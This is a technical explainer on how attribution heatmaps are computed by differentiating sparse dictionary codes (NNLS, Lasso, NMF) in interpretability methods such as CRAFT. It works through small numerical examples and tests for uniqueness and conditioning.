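# How fragile are explanations that differentiate through an optimization step

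## What it means to differentiate through a fitted code

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. A network processes an image or a passage of text in layers, and each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activation. One entry seldom means much by itself, so a common approach is to rewrite the whole list as a sum of simpler pieces: a certain amount of a direction that tends to go with wheels, a certain amount of one that goes with grass, and none of thousands of others. Researchers usually then want to know which pixels or words these amounts came from, and several methods use a derivative to find out. But the amounts are the solution to an optimization problem, and such a solution can have a misleading derivative, or none at all, even when nothing looks wrong.

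### Activations, atoms and codes

The vocabulary comes from signal processing. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, approximate a signal by adding up a few columns of a matrix. The matrix is the dictionary and its columns are the atoms. Here the signal is an activation a, and the atoms d₁, d₂, … are directions in the same space, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The code u is the list of coefficients in

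a ≈ Du = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + …

and the atoms whose coefficients are not zero make up the active set.

In a small example, the activation has two coordinates and the dictionary has two atoms, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. The activation (1.8, 0.6) equals d₁ + d₂, so its code is (1, 1) and both atoms are active.

Dictionaries for language models often have many more atoms than the activation has coordinates, on the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition). Infinitely many codes then reproduce the same activation, and researchers usually prefer a sparse one, with few active atoms. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why a matrix multiplication is not enough to find it. If a hundred out of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover the code from about 920 dimensions,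 while a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough only for the nonlinear method.

### Three inner problems

An inner problem is an optimization whose solution somebody then differentiates. Three of them cover most of the methods at issue here.

Nonnegative least squares (NNLS) takes the dictionary as given:

minimize ½‖a − Du‖² over all u with no negative entries.

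The fitted code is the one that reconstructs the activation most closely while only adding atoms. Subtraction is ruled out because a concept such as "wheel" can be present or absent, but not present in a negative amount. A coefficient is zero wherever it would otherwise be negative.

The Lasso also takes the dictionary as given, but it charges for coefficients:

minimize ½‖a − Du‖² + λ(|u₁| + |u₂| + …).

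The number λ sets the penalty per unit of coefficient size. An atom gets a coefficient of exactly zero if it doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty, and the remaining coefficients come out somewhat too small. With λ = 0.1, the code in the two-atom example shrinks from (1, 1) to about (0.944, 0.944). When the dictionary is also learned, the atoms need a cap on their length. Otherwise, as Mairal and colleagues point out, the atoms can grow without limit while the coefficients shrink to match, and the penalty stops having any effect.

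Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) fits dictionary and codes together. Stack many activations as the columns of a matrix A and their codes as the columns of U:

minimize ½‖A − DU‖² over all D and U with no negative entries,

where the double bars now mean the sum of squared errors over the whole matrix. The task is to find a set of parts, and a recipe for each activation, such that everything is built by addition. Since nothing can cancel anything else, the parts tend to be readable as parts, which is the attraction that *Non-negative matrix factorization using the R package nnmf* (2026) describes for data where a negative contribution would have no physical meaning.

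In practice, these problems are often solved in sequence. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) runs NMF once on the activations of many image crops, then freezes the dictionary and solves an NNLS problem for each new image. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that CRAFT and two other well-known concept extraction methods for image classifiers, one of them based on clustering, are all forms of dictionary learning. The approach is also available for text through *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for language models that includes NMF and several related methods.

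### From pixels or tokens to a coefficient

An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a number inside the network or at its output. Poché and colleagues sort attribution methods into two families. Perturbation methods change the input and observe how the output changes. Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which is equivalent to an infinitesimal perturbation. Pixels are already numbers, so the derivative can be taken with respect to them directly. For text, the derivative is with respect to the vector that represents each token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then condenses each vector of derivatives into one score.

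With a code in the middle, attribution can run in two directions, and only one of them is delicate. To ask how much a concept mattered to the network's output, one differentiates the output with respect to u. That path goes through the product Du and then the rest of the network, all of it ordinary arithmetic. To ask where in the input a concept came from, one has to go the other way, from the input x through the activation to the code, and the chain rule splits the derivative in two:

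∂u₁/∂x = (∂u₁/∂a) · (∂a/∂x).

The right-hand factor is the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel or token, and any deep learning framework computes it by backpropagation. The factor ∂u₁/∂a is less straightforward. Frameworks differentiate a function by applying known rules to each elementary step in its formula, but the solution of an optimization problem usually has no formula in terms of its inputs, as Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*. Instead, the solution is defined by the conditions it must satisfy, and a solver searches for it. One can either backpropagate through the solver's iterations (unrolled differentiation) or differentiate those conditions (implicit differentiation, which rests on the implicit function theorem).

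A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the difficulty because it is a small network trained to output the code in one pass. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinearity, so backpropagation handles it like any other layer. SAEs have been the dominant choice for language models because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, running a solver for every activation does not scale. But solvers are back in use. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) computes a nonnegative sparse code for each activation with FISTA, an accelerated form of gradient descent, and then refits the coefficients for another 5 to 30 iterations. The benefit varies. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that solving per activation, with a dictionary learned for the purpose, beat one popular kind of SAE on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. On the same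 model, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs that pick atoms one at a time reconstruct activations better than one-pass SAEs, but their codes are worse for detecting known concepts.

### Why the gradient goes negative

The two-atom example does have a formula, at least near the activation (1.8, 0.6). Only d₂ reaches into the second coordinate, so u₂ must be a₂/0.6. Whatever d₂ then contributes to the first coordinate, d₁ no longer has to supply:

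u₁ = a₁ − (0.8/0.6)a₂ ≈ a₁ − 1.333a₂.

The gradient of the first coefficient is therefore (1, −1.333). This looks wrong at first because the first atom, (1, 0), is zero in the second coordinate, yet the gradient's second entry is negative and larger in magnitude than its first.

If a₂ rises by 0.1, reproducing the new activation takes 0.167 more of the second atom, which also adds 0.133 to the first coordinate. The total in the first coordinate has not changed, so the first atom's contribution must fall by 0.133. The derivative is negative because both atoms can account for the same part of the activation. The atoms, the activation and the code are all nonnegative here, but the gradient is not, so the additivity that makes NMF parts easy to interpret does not carry over to their derivatives.

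This affects heatmaps over the input. Suppose brightening a pixel raises a₁ by 0.4 and a₂ by 0.3, which moves the activation exactly along the second atom. The pixel's attribution for the first concept is 0.4 − 1.333 × 0.3 = 0, even though the move has a positive component along the first atom. A pixel that raises only a₂ gets a negative attribution for that concept.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, found the same thing in linear regression. Their data combine a signal along (1, 0) with an irrelevant component, the distractor, along (1, 1), and the weights that recover the signal are (1, −1). If the distractor's direction changes, the weights change too, even though the signal's direction stays the same. A gradient therefore describes how to extract a quantity from the input, and it may look quite unlike the quantity itself. Multiplying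 the gradient by the input, a popular variant and the default in *Interpreto*, does not remove the problem. In the two-atom example it gives (1.8, −0.8), whose entries add up to the coefficient, 1, as one would hope. But only (1, 0) of that comes from the first atom's share of the activation. The remaining (0.8, −0.8) comes from the second atom's share, and its entries sum to zero.

The derivative (1, −1.333) is correct, but someone who expects a picture of the atom will misread it however well the software works.

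### A derivative borrowed from optimizers

Most of what anyone knows about such derivatives comes from bilevel optimization, in which the objective of one problem contains the solution of another. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe it as a leader who must choose while anticipating a follower's best response. The standard case in machine learning is tuning a setting such as λ: the inner problem trains a model for a given λ, and the outer problem looks for the λ whose trained model makes the fewest errors on fresh data. To run gradient descent on the outer problem one needs the derivative of the inner solution. Explanation methods take over that derivative and leave the outer problem behind. (Influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more, do likewise.)

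An optimizer doesn't need the exact derivative. It needs a descent direction, meaning any direction in which a small enough step lowers the loss, and it can correct errors at the next step. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021) use this in *JFB* to train networks whose output is the solution of an equation. The exact gradient for these networks contains the inverse of a large matrix. They leave the inverse out, prove that under certain conditions the remainder is still a descent direction, and train networks that compete with conventional ones.

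In the two-atom example, the same shortcut changes the gradient of u₁ to (1, 0), up to scale. Moving the activation in this direction still increases u₁, but the vector is inaccurate as an attribution. It is 53 degrees from the correct gradient, and its second entry, which should be the largest, is zero. Attributions are read entry by entry, and no later step corrects these errors.

*Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) differentiates a sparse code to tune its dictionary for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. The code has no derivative at points where the active set changes, but these points are so rare that they don't affect the average over the data, which is all that training uses. The proof also requires a small extra penalty on squared coefficients to keep the code unique and stable. Most of the experiments set this penalty to zero and still gave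 satisfactory results, but one did not converge without it. A heatmap for a single image involves no averaging over the data, so it is unreliable if the image falls at a point where the active set changes.

### What has to hold

Four things must be true of the inner problem before ∂u/∂a deserves an entry-by-entry reading, and the two-atom example can break each of them.

The inner problem must have only one solution. If we add a third atom, (0, 1), the activation (1.8, 0.6) still has the old code (1, 1, 0), but it also has the code (1.8, 0, 0.6) and every mixture of the two. The gradient of the first coefficient is (1, −1.333) under the old code and (1, 0) under the new one. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly, so both are optimal for NNLS. For ties like this in bilevel optimization, Pujara and Sinha describe an optimistic convention, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's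 favour, and a pessimistic one, in which ties go against the leader. Both conventions need a leader with an objective. An explanation has none, so the choice of code depends on the solver unless the researcher states a rule.

The problem must be well conditioned, meaning that small changes in the activation must not produce large changes in the code. If the second atom moves closer to the first, to (0.98, 0.199), the gradient of the first coefficient becomes (1, −4.92). This gradient is still correct, but noise in the activation's second coordinate is now multiplied almost five times in the coefficient.

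The solver must get close enough to the solution, and a code that looks accurate is poor evidence that it has. A single gradient step of size 0.5 from zero gives the code (0.9, 0.9), which is within a tenth of the right answer. But backpropagating through that step gives the first coefficient a gradient of (0.5, 0), which doesn't reflect the competition between the atoms at all.

The active set must also stay fixed. If a₂ rises while a₁ is held at 1.8, the first coefficient falls steadily and reaches zero at a₂ = 1.35, where NNLS stops it from going lower. Its gradient is (1, −1.333) just before that point and (0, 0) just after, and the derivative does not exist at the point itself.

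All four take the dictionary as given. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate the question of whether a known dictionary determines the code from the question of whether the data determine the dictionary, and the answer to the first can be yes without settling the second. Suppose a second training run finds the same first atom but puts the other at (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 0.6) now has the code (1.35, 0.75), and the gradient of the first coefficient is (1, −0.75). The first atom's attribution has changed because the other atom moved. For an attribution to stay the same after retraining, the new dictionary therefore has to recover both the atom under study and the atoms active alongside it.

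## Writing down the derivative a pipeline computes

Two pipelines can produce the same code for the same activation and still compute different gradients. The gradient depends on what the software holds fixed and on whether it gets the code by fully solving an inner optimization problem, stopping a solver early or running an encoder. Checking an attribution should therefore start with writing down which derivative the pipeline computes. For a fixed dictionary and a fully solved code, this takes only a few lines of algebra.

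### The implicit function theorem

Suppose the solution is defined by equations, as many as there are unknowns in u. Gather them into one function F, so that F(u, a) = 0 at the solution. When the activation changes a little, the code has to change in a way that keeps F at zero:

(∂F/∂u)(∂u/∂a) + ∂F/∂a = 0.

Solving for the derivative of the code gives

∂u/∂a = −(∂F/∂u)⁻¹(∂F/∂a).

By the implicit function theorem, this works if F is continuously differentiable near the solution and the square matrix ∂F/∂u is invertible there. Every activation close enough to a then has exactly one solution close to u, and that solution varies smoothly with the activation.

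The equation u² = a is about the simplest example. With F = u² − a, the formula gives a slope of 1/(2u). At a = 4, the solution u = 2 gives 1/4, which is the slope of the square root there, and the other solution, u = −2, gives −1/4. The theorem is local, so it gives the slope of whichever solution one starts from, even if that solution is the wrong one. At a = 0 the divisor 2u is zero, so the theorem does not apply, and the square root has no finite slope there.

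### The Jacobian for a fixed dictionary

NNLS has an inequality in it, since no coefficient may be negative. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for an optimum under inequality constraints, supply the missing equations. They introduce one extra number per atom, the dual variable vᵢ, which is the rate at which the error ½‖a − Du‖² would rise if that atom's coefficient rose slightly. A code solves NNLS exactly when four things hold:

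1. v = Dᵀ(Du − a), which is just the formula for those rates (stationarity).
2. No coefficient is negative (primal feasibility).
3. No rate is negative, since otherwise raising that coefficient would reduce the error (dual feasibility).
4. uᵢvᵢ = 0 for every atom (complementary slackness). A positive coefficient could move either way, so its rate has to be zero. Only a coefficient sitting at zero can have a positive rate.

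Conditions 1 and 4 are equations, and together they make up F. Differentiating condition 4 gives uᵢdvᵢ + vᵢduᵢ = 0. For an active atom, vᵢ is zero and uᵢ is not, so dvᵢ must be zero. For an inactive atom with a positive rate it is the other way round: duᵢ must be zero, and the coefficient stays where it is. Write S for the active set and D_S for the matrix of active atoms. Condition 1 then reduces to D_SᵀD_S du_S = D_Sᵀda, and so

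∂u_S/∂a = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ = D_S⁺,

while the derivative of every other coefficient is zero. The matrix D_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the active atoms, which turns an activation into the ordinary least-squares coefficients for those atoms.

The derivation also shows where invertibility can fail. If the active atoms are linearly dependent, D_SᵀD_S has no inverse. If some atom has both uᵢ = 0 and vᵢ = 0, its row in the derivative of condition 4 is all zeros.

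In the two-atom example, with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and the activation (1.8, 0.6), both atoms are active. The matrix D_SᵀD_S has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and the derivative has rows (1, −1.333) and (0, 1.667). The first row is the gradient found earlier by direct substitution. If the activation is (1.8, 1.5) instead, the code is (0, 2.34), and v₁ is 0.072, so using any of the first atom would make the fit worse. The derivative's rows are then (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Only the second atom is active, so the gradient of its coefficient is the atom itself.

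Each row of D_S⁺ has a dot product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every other active atom, so the pixel that moved the activation along d₂ got no attribution for the first concept. The rows also lie in the span of the active atoms. With 25 atoms in a layer of 2,048 channels, a typical size for an image classifier, there are at least 2,023 independent directions in which a small change to the activation leaves the code unchanged. If the network encodes something important along one of these directions, a heatmap for a coefficient will not show it.

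The Lasso has nearly the same derivation. Its solution on the active set is

u_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹(D_Sᵀa − λs),

where s holds the signs of the active coefficients. The term λs doesn't depend on the activation, so the Jacobian is again D_S⁺. In the two-atom example, a penalty of 0.1 shrinks the code but leaves the gradient at (1, −1.333). The penalty can change the gradient only by changing which atoms are active.

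### From crops to pixels in CRAFT

CRAFT is the best-documented explanation method that uses this derivative. Fel and colleagues start with all the images that a network assigns to one class, including misclassified ones, to keep the concepts behind its mistakes. They cut these images into crops, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, record the activations at one layer and average them over positions. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the rest of the frame with a constant value, which can bias the explanation. Many classifiers already train on crops, so crops are less unusual as inputs. CRAFT then applies NMF with 25 concepts to the averaged activations and freezes the resulting dictionary for its NNLS fits.

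The next step is to compute ∂u/∂a. The exact Jacobian uses the pseudoinverse of only the active atoms, those with positive coefficients. Fel and colleagues reject the shortcut of using the pseudoinverse of the whole dictionary because it ignores the ban on negative coefficients. The two methods give different gradients only when at least one of the 25 concepts is absent, meaning its coefficient is zero. At the activation (1.8, 1.5), for example, the pseudoinverse of both atoms would give the first concept a coefficient of −0.2 and a gradient of (1, −1.333), while NNLS gives it a coefficient and gradient of zero.

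Fel and colleagues build F by stacking only the equations among the KKT conditions, leaving out the inequalities, so F is also zero at some codes that are not optimal. In the running example, the code (1.8, 0) satisfies both equations, but v₂ is −0.36, so adding some of the second atom would improve the fit. At that code, the implicit formula gives the first coefficient a gradient of (1, 0), which is a correct derivative of the wrong solution. Checking the signs of u and v reveals the error, which is not visible from the formula alone.

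The usual NMF routine, in the scikit-learn library, does not return the dual variables, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver based on ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers, which switches between improving the fit and enforcing the constraints). They start it from scikit-learn's solution to save time. A reader who wants only the derivative can keep the original solver, because Condition 1 gives v from any finished solution with a matrix multiplication.

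CRAFT then carries the derivative from the activation back to the pixels, one concept at a time. For concept i, the implicit step gives the vector w = ∂uᵢ/∂a. The software treats w as a constant, computes the scalar w · a(x), and backpropagates it to the image. By the chain rule, the result is exactly ∂uᵢ/∂x. With 25 concepts, this takes 25 backward passes. Forward-mode differentiation would take one pass per input value, or about 150,000 passes for a 224 × 224 colour image.

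Any gradient-based heatmap method can use the result. For example, Fel and colleagues explain a picture of a chainsaw with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a layer by their average gradients. Perturbation methods are also an option and require only repeated NNLS solves, not ∂u/∂a.

### Solving the linear system

The formula for the derivative contains an inverse, and Fel and colleagues do not compute it explicitly. They solve the corresponding linear system with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors. The standard guarantee for conjugate gradient requires a symmetric positive definite matrix. The KKT matrix is not symmetric. In the running example, with the two coefficients first and the two dual variables after them, it is

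```
1     0.8   −1     0
0.8   1      0    −1
0     0      1     0
0     0      0     1
```

To get the gradient of one coefficient by backpropagation, the software solves a system with the transpose of this matrix, which is also not symmetric. On a symmetric positive definite matrix of this size, conjugate gradient would reach the exact answer within four steps. Here, four steps of plain conjugate gradient give a gradient of about (9.5, −6.6) for the first coefficient, instead of the correct (1, −1.333).

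The usual remedy is to multiply both sides of the system Mx = b by Mᵀ. The matrix MᵀM is symmetric, and it is positive definite whenever M is invertible. JAXopt's *Linear system solving*, part of the documentation of the library that CRAFT uses for this step, lists one routine for the original system and another for this "normal equation". JAXopt uses the second by default when it attaches an implicit derivative to a root-finding solver. The CRAFT appendix says "Conjugate Gradient" without naming the variant, so CRAFT probably ran the safe default, but this is not certain. (The appendix does name a plain conjugate gradient routine elsewhere. That one serves a step inside the ADMM solver, where the matrix is symmetric.)

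The remedy makes conjugate gradient slower because it raises the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the example, this ratio is 9 for D_SᵀD_S and about 228 for MᵀM.

The iterative approach is unnecessary when the dictionary is frozen. One image has 25 coefficients and 25 dual variables, and once the active set is known, the problem reduces to a symmetric matrix of at most 25 by 25, which any linear algebra library can factorize directly. The iterative approach makes sense for the joint problem, where the dictionary is also unknown and 1,000 crops with 2,048 channels give a system with 152,400 unknowns.

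There is also a formulation without dual variables. The NNLS solution is the one code that a projected gradient step leaves unchanged (assuming there is only one solution):

u = max(0, u − ηDᵀ(Du − a)),

where η is any positive step size. Differentiating this equation gives the same Jacobian from half as many unknowns. A GitHub contributor, Algue-Rythme, in *[WIP] Non Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF) and NNLS*, noticed the alternative after writing an ADMM solver with dual variables and offering it to JAXopt in 2022. One of the library's maintainers replied that this would have been his first thought as well. The to-do list for that draft includes repairing the implicit derivative, because some tests were failing, and the draft was still unmerged in April 2026. It has the same design as the solver in CRAFT's appendix but does not mention CRAFT, so it is no evidence that the published maps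 are wrong. It does suggest that an experienced programmer can get this derivative wrong, and that a numerical check is worth the few minutes it takes.

### What the maps added for human participants

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, then guessed its prediction for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help. One group saw the concepts with the maps that locate them in each image, and another saw only the concepts.

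| Task | Concepts and maps | Concepts alone | Participants (with maps / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 32 / 22 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 32 / 31 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 22 / 26 |

On huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias in the classifier, average accuracy was 94% with the maps and 85% without. The gain is sizeable, but the groups were small and the published scores have no error bars. On leaves, the difference was 1.5 percentage points, and the group without maps did better in the last of the three rounds (89% against 86%). On foxes, both groups scored close to chance and did worse than people who had seen no explanations.

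Ordinary attribution maps have a similar record. Fel (2024) concluded in *Sparks of Explainability* that they can expose biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones.

The study measured whether people benefit from seeing where a concept is. It did not test the derivative, because no group saw maps made another way. A map that puts the concept in roughly the right place would probably help about as much.

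Fel and colleagues also measured how fast the network's output changes as they remove or restore concepts in order of importance. They ran this experiment with five random seeds on 100,000 images each, and they cite the low variance between runs as reassurance about NMF, whose solution may not be unique. The experiment doesn't test the stability of the heatmaps, because it only runs forward from the code to the output and never uses ∂u/∂a. Two dictionaries could also produce similar curves while dividing the activations differently among their atoms, and the heatmaps would then differ. The paper's check with a randomized network shows that the extracted concepts depend on the trained weights, but it doesn't test the stability of the maps either.

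### What the released code draws

Someone who installs CRAFT today may not be using the implicit derivative. Fel and colleagues released their code as the craft-xai package, whose README shows one call that fits the dictionary and another that estimates the importance of each concept. The README leaves visualization to separate notebooks and doesn't mention implicit differentiation or JAX, the framework they used to write the paper's derivative.

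Xplique, a toolbox of explanation methods, contains a second implementation of CRAFT. Its documentation, also by Fel and colleagues, lists implicit differentiation among CRAFT's ingredients. But the functions that draw the maps take only an image, the concepts to show, and display settings such as a percentile below which the map stays blank, with no setting for a gradient or an attribution method. The documentation also strongly recommends splitting the network before its global average pooling layer, so that the activations keep their positions. Politecnico di Torino's *Solution Lab5 CXAI CRAFT* (2024), a worked exercise for students, follows this advice with a ResNet50 and images 256 pixels square. The network shrinks each side by a factor of 32, leaving an 8-by-8 grid of activations.

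The released software most likely fits a separate code at each position and displays the coefficients as a heatmap enlarged to the size of the image, which requires no derivative. This map shows how much of a concept the code assigns to each position, whereas a gradient shows which changes to the image would raise or lower the coefficient. A coefficient map has no negative values and is unaffected when the derivative is undefined, but it still depends on the code being unique. Its resolution is also misleading, because each of the 64 activations depends on a large part of the image. A user can check whether the plotted map shows coefficients by comparing it with those that Xplique's transform function returns.

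The two kinds of map can look the same. Suppose an image has two positions, with activations (2, 0) and (1.6, 1.2), whose average is (1.8, 0.6). Solving NNLS at each position gives the first concept coefficients of 2 and 0. Grad-CAM, applied at the same layer to the coefficient of the averaged activation, takes the dot product of each position's activation with (1, −1.333) and divides by the number of positions. This gives 1 and 0, the same map at half the scale. The maps differ when a position has different active atoms from the image as a whole, or when the gradient continues to the pixels instead of stopping at this layer.

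It is hard to say how common the implicit derivative is in interpretability. Tools for computing it are easy to find. The JAXopt guide has worked examples for the Lasso and for sparse coding, and JaxNNLS is an NNLS solver that supports backpropagation, though it requires DᵀD to be positive definite, which excludes any dictionary with more atoms than the activation has coordinates. But these tools are general-purpose, so their existence is little evidence of how people explain networks. Concept toolboxes seem to use simpler maps. The Kempner Institute's *Visualization Modules*, part of the Overcomplete library, for example, overlay concept activations on the image. CRAFT remains the clearest example of an explanation method designed around the derivative, but even its released software appears not to use it.

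### Refitted dictionaries, unrolled solvers and encoders

The Jacobian is D_S⁺ when the dictionary is frozen and the code is fully solved. Three other setups are common enough to check for, and each has a different derivative.

Some pipelines refit the dictionary whenever the activations change, so the atoms move along with the code. Suppose a₂ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the running example. With frozen atoms, the first coefficient falls by 0.133. A refit could instead change the second atom to (0.8, 0.7), which reproduces the new activation with the old code, (1, 1), and then the first coefficient doesn't fall at all. When the fit includes thousands of crops, one image moves the atoms much less than this, but the derivative is still a different quantity. CRAFT's appendix writes out F for the joint problem, although its maps use the frozen dictionary. (The joint problem also has a singular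 matrix, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients changes nothing in the fit.)

Other pipelines backpropagate through the solver. The NNLS function in Optax, a JAX library, runs a fixed number of projected gradient steps, set by the user. Backpropagating through it differentiates those steps, whether or not they reached the solution. The function's "unroll" argument only controls how the software compiles the loop, so setting it to 1 does not switch off unrolled differentiation.

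An SAE has an encoder in place of the solver. In the basic design it computes

uᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

with a learned vector eᵢ and a learned constant bᵢ. The gradient of an active coefficient is eᵢ, the same vector regardless of which other atoms are active. The corresponding row of D_S⁺ changes with the company the atom keeps.

An encoder can therefore produce the same code as NNLS but have a different gradient. Let each eᵢ be the atom dᵢ itself, and let both constants be −0.8. For the activation (1.8, 0.6), the encoder's output is (1, 1), the same as the NNLS solution, but the gradient of its first coefficient is (1, 0). The two codes differ as soon as the activation changes. At (1.8, 0.7), NNLS gives the first concept a coefficient of 0.867, while the encoder still gives it 1.

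Either gradient can be correct, depending on what "the amount of this concept" means. If it means the encoder's output, (1, 0) is the exact derivative, and attribution graphs for language models build on derivatives of this kind. As the derivative of the best sparse code for the SAE's dictionary, (1, 0) is an approximation.

Scores for the codes do not measure how good the approximation is. The reconstruction and detection scores in the 2026 comparison of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B both depend on the values of the code, and in the example those values were perfect. In SAEs that pick atoms one at a time, the gradients do account for some of the competition between atoms, because each pick changes what is left to fit with the next atom. The first atom gets no such correction unless the method refits it later.

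You can tell which derivative a pipeline computes without reading its source code by taking the gradient of one coefficient with respect to the activation, not the pixels, and computing its dot product with each active atom. If the derivative is exact and the dictionary is frozen, the result is 1 for the coefficient's own atom and 0 for the others, because D_S⁺D_S is the identity matrix.

| How the pipeline gets the code | Gradient of u₁ | Product with d₁ | Product with d₂ |
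|---|---|---|---|
| NNLS, fully solved, dictionary frozen | (1, −1.333) | 1 | 0 |
| One unrolled gradient step of size 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The encoder above | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |

An inaccurate linear solve can also produce other values, as can damping, in which some software adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. If the products differ from the expected values, the next step is to change the activation slightly, recompute the code from scratch and compare the change in the code with the gradient's prediction. If the pipeline refits its dictionary, the recomputation has to include the factorization.

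## Checking whether the code is unique

The formula D_S⁺ starts from the code the solver returns. If other codes fit the activation equally well, each has its own gradient, and you can't tell from the solver's code or the heatmap that the others exist.

Three atoms in two dimensions are enough to see this. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.707, 0.707), and let the activation be (1, 1). The third atom points halfway between the other two, so it can stand in for them. Every code of the form

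(1 − 0.707t, 1 − 0.707t, t), with t between 0 and 1.414,

is nonnegative and reproduces the activation exactly, so all of them solve NNLS.

Three standard solvers, each starting from zero, stop at three different codes. Coordinate descent updates one coefficient at a time. It sets u₁ to 1, then u₂ to 1, which fits the activation exactly. Gradient descent updates all the coefficients together and ends at the minimum-norm code, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. An active-set method starts with d₃, the atom that best matches the activation, and stops there because d₃ alone is enough to fit it. This code also has the smallest sum of coefficients.

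| Which code | Code at (1, 1) | Gradient of u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| First two atoms (coordinate descent) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Minimum norm (gradient descent) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | (0.75, −0.25) |
| Smallest sum (active-set method) | (0, 0, 1.414) | (1, −1) if a₁ > a₂, (0, 0) if a₁ < a₂ |

For the smallest-sum code, u₁ is a₁ − a₂ on one side of the diagonal a₁ = a₂ and zero on the other. The activation (1, 1) lies on the diagonal, where u₁ has no derivative.

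Suppose a pixel raises both coordinates equally. It gets a positive attribution for the first concept with coordinate descent, half as much with gradient descent, and none with the active-set method. Reordering the atoms in the dictionary can alone change the heatmap, because coordinate descent stops at (0, 0, 1.414) if d₃ comes first.

### The rank test for NNLS

NNLS has exactly one solution for every activation if the atoms are linearly independent, meaning that D has full column rank. CRAFT's dictionary has far fewer atoms than the layer has channels, so its atoms will usually be independent. The rank is still worth computing, because a factorization can return a duplicate atom or an atom of zeros. If D has full column rank, that one computation establishes uniqueness for every image as long as the dictionary stays frozen. If a dictionary has more atoms than the activation has coordinates,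 the atoms cannot be independent, and uniqueness has to be checked separately for each activation.

A test for uniqueness has to include the inactive atoms that could enter the code without raising the error, even though only active atoms appear in D_S⁺. For example, the active atoms of the code (1, 1, 0) are perpendicular, and therefore independent, but that code is still one of infinitely many optimal codes. The dual variable vᵢ, the rate at which the error rises with coefficient i, identifies the inactive atoms to include. An atom is tied if this rate is zero. Every active atom is tied, and in the example so is d₃.

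The code is unique if the tied atoms are linearly independent. All optimal codes give the same reconstruction, so they share the same rates and can use only tied atoms. If those atoms are independent, they can add up to that reconstruction in only one way.

When every tied atom is active, the converse also holds, so if the tied atoms are dependent, other codes exist. Otherwise the test can flag a code that is unique. At the activation (1, 0), for example, all three atoms are tied and dependent, but (1, 0, 0) is the only code because any alternative would need a negative coefficient. The flag is still useful there because the active set changes at that point, which makes the gradient unreliable.

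The rates are v = Dᵀ(Du − a), so if the reconstruction is perfect, they are all zero and every atom is tied. Now suppose some error remains, the activation has n coordinates, and any n atoms are linearly independent. The tied atoms must all be perpendicular to the error, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. At most n − 1 atoms fit in that space, and they are independent, so the code is unique. With the three atoms above, the activation (1, −0.2) has the nearest reconstruction (1, 0) and the rates (0, 0.2, 0.141). Only the first atom is tied, so (1, 0, 0) is the only code.

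When NNLS has more atoms than coordinates, a perfect reconstruction suggests that the code is not unique. The activation usually lies well inside the region the atoms can reach, where infinitely many codes reconstruct it perfectly.

In floating-point arithmetic the rates are never exactly zero, so the test needs a threshold, and the solver's accuracy is a sensible choice. Nearly dependent atoms will pass the test, but they make the code sensitive, which is a separate problem.

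### General position for the Lasso

The Lasso's penalty breaks most ties. The coefficients in the three-atom example add up to 2 − 0.414t, so the penalty is smallest when t is largest. With λ = 0.1, the only solution is (0, 0, 1.314).

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the Lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. All of its solutions give the same reconstruction and, for a positive λ, the same sum of absolute coefficients. The counterpart of the tied atoms is the equicorrelation set, which contains all atoms whose dot product with the remaining error equals λ in absolute value. If these atoms are independent, the solution is unique. Here too, checking only the active atoms doesn't establish uniqueness, because some Lasso solution with independent active atoms always exists, even when there are infinitely many others.

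The equicorrelation set is available only after solving. A condition on the dictionary alone is general position: no two atoms coincide, no line through two atoms contains a third, no plane through three contains a fourth, and so on up to the dimension of the activation. The condition must also hold after flipping the sign of any of the atoms. The lines and planes don't have to pass through the origin, so a dictionary with far more atoms than coordinates can satisfy it. If it does, the Lasso has one solution for every activation and every positive λ. (Both tests are now standard enough that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) sets them as exercises.)

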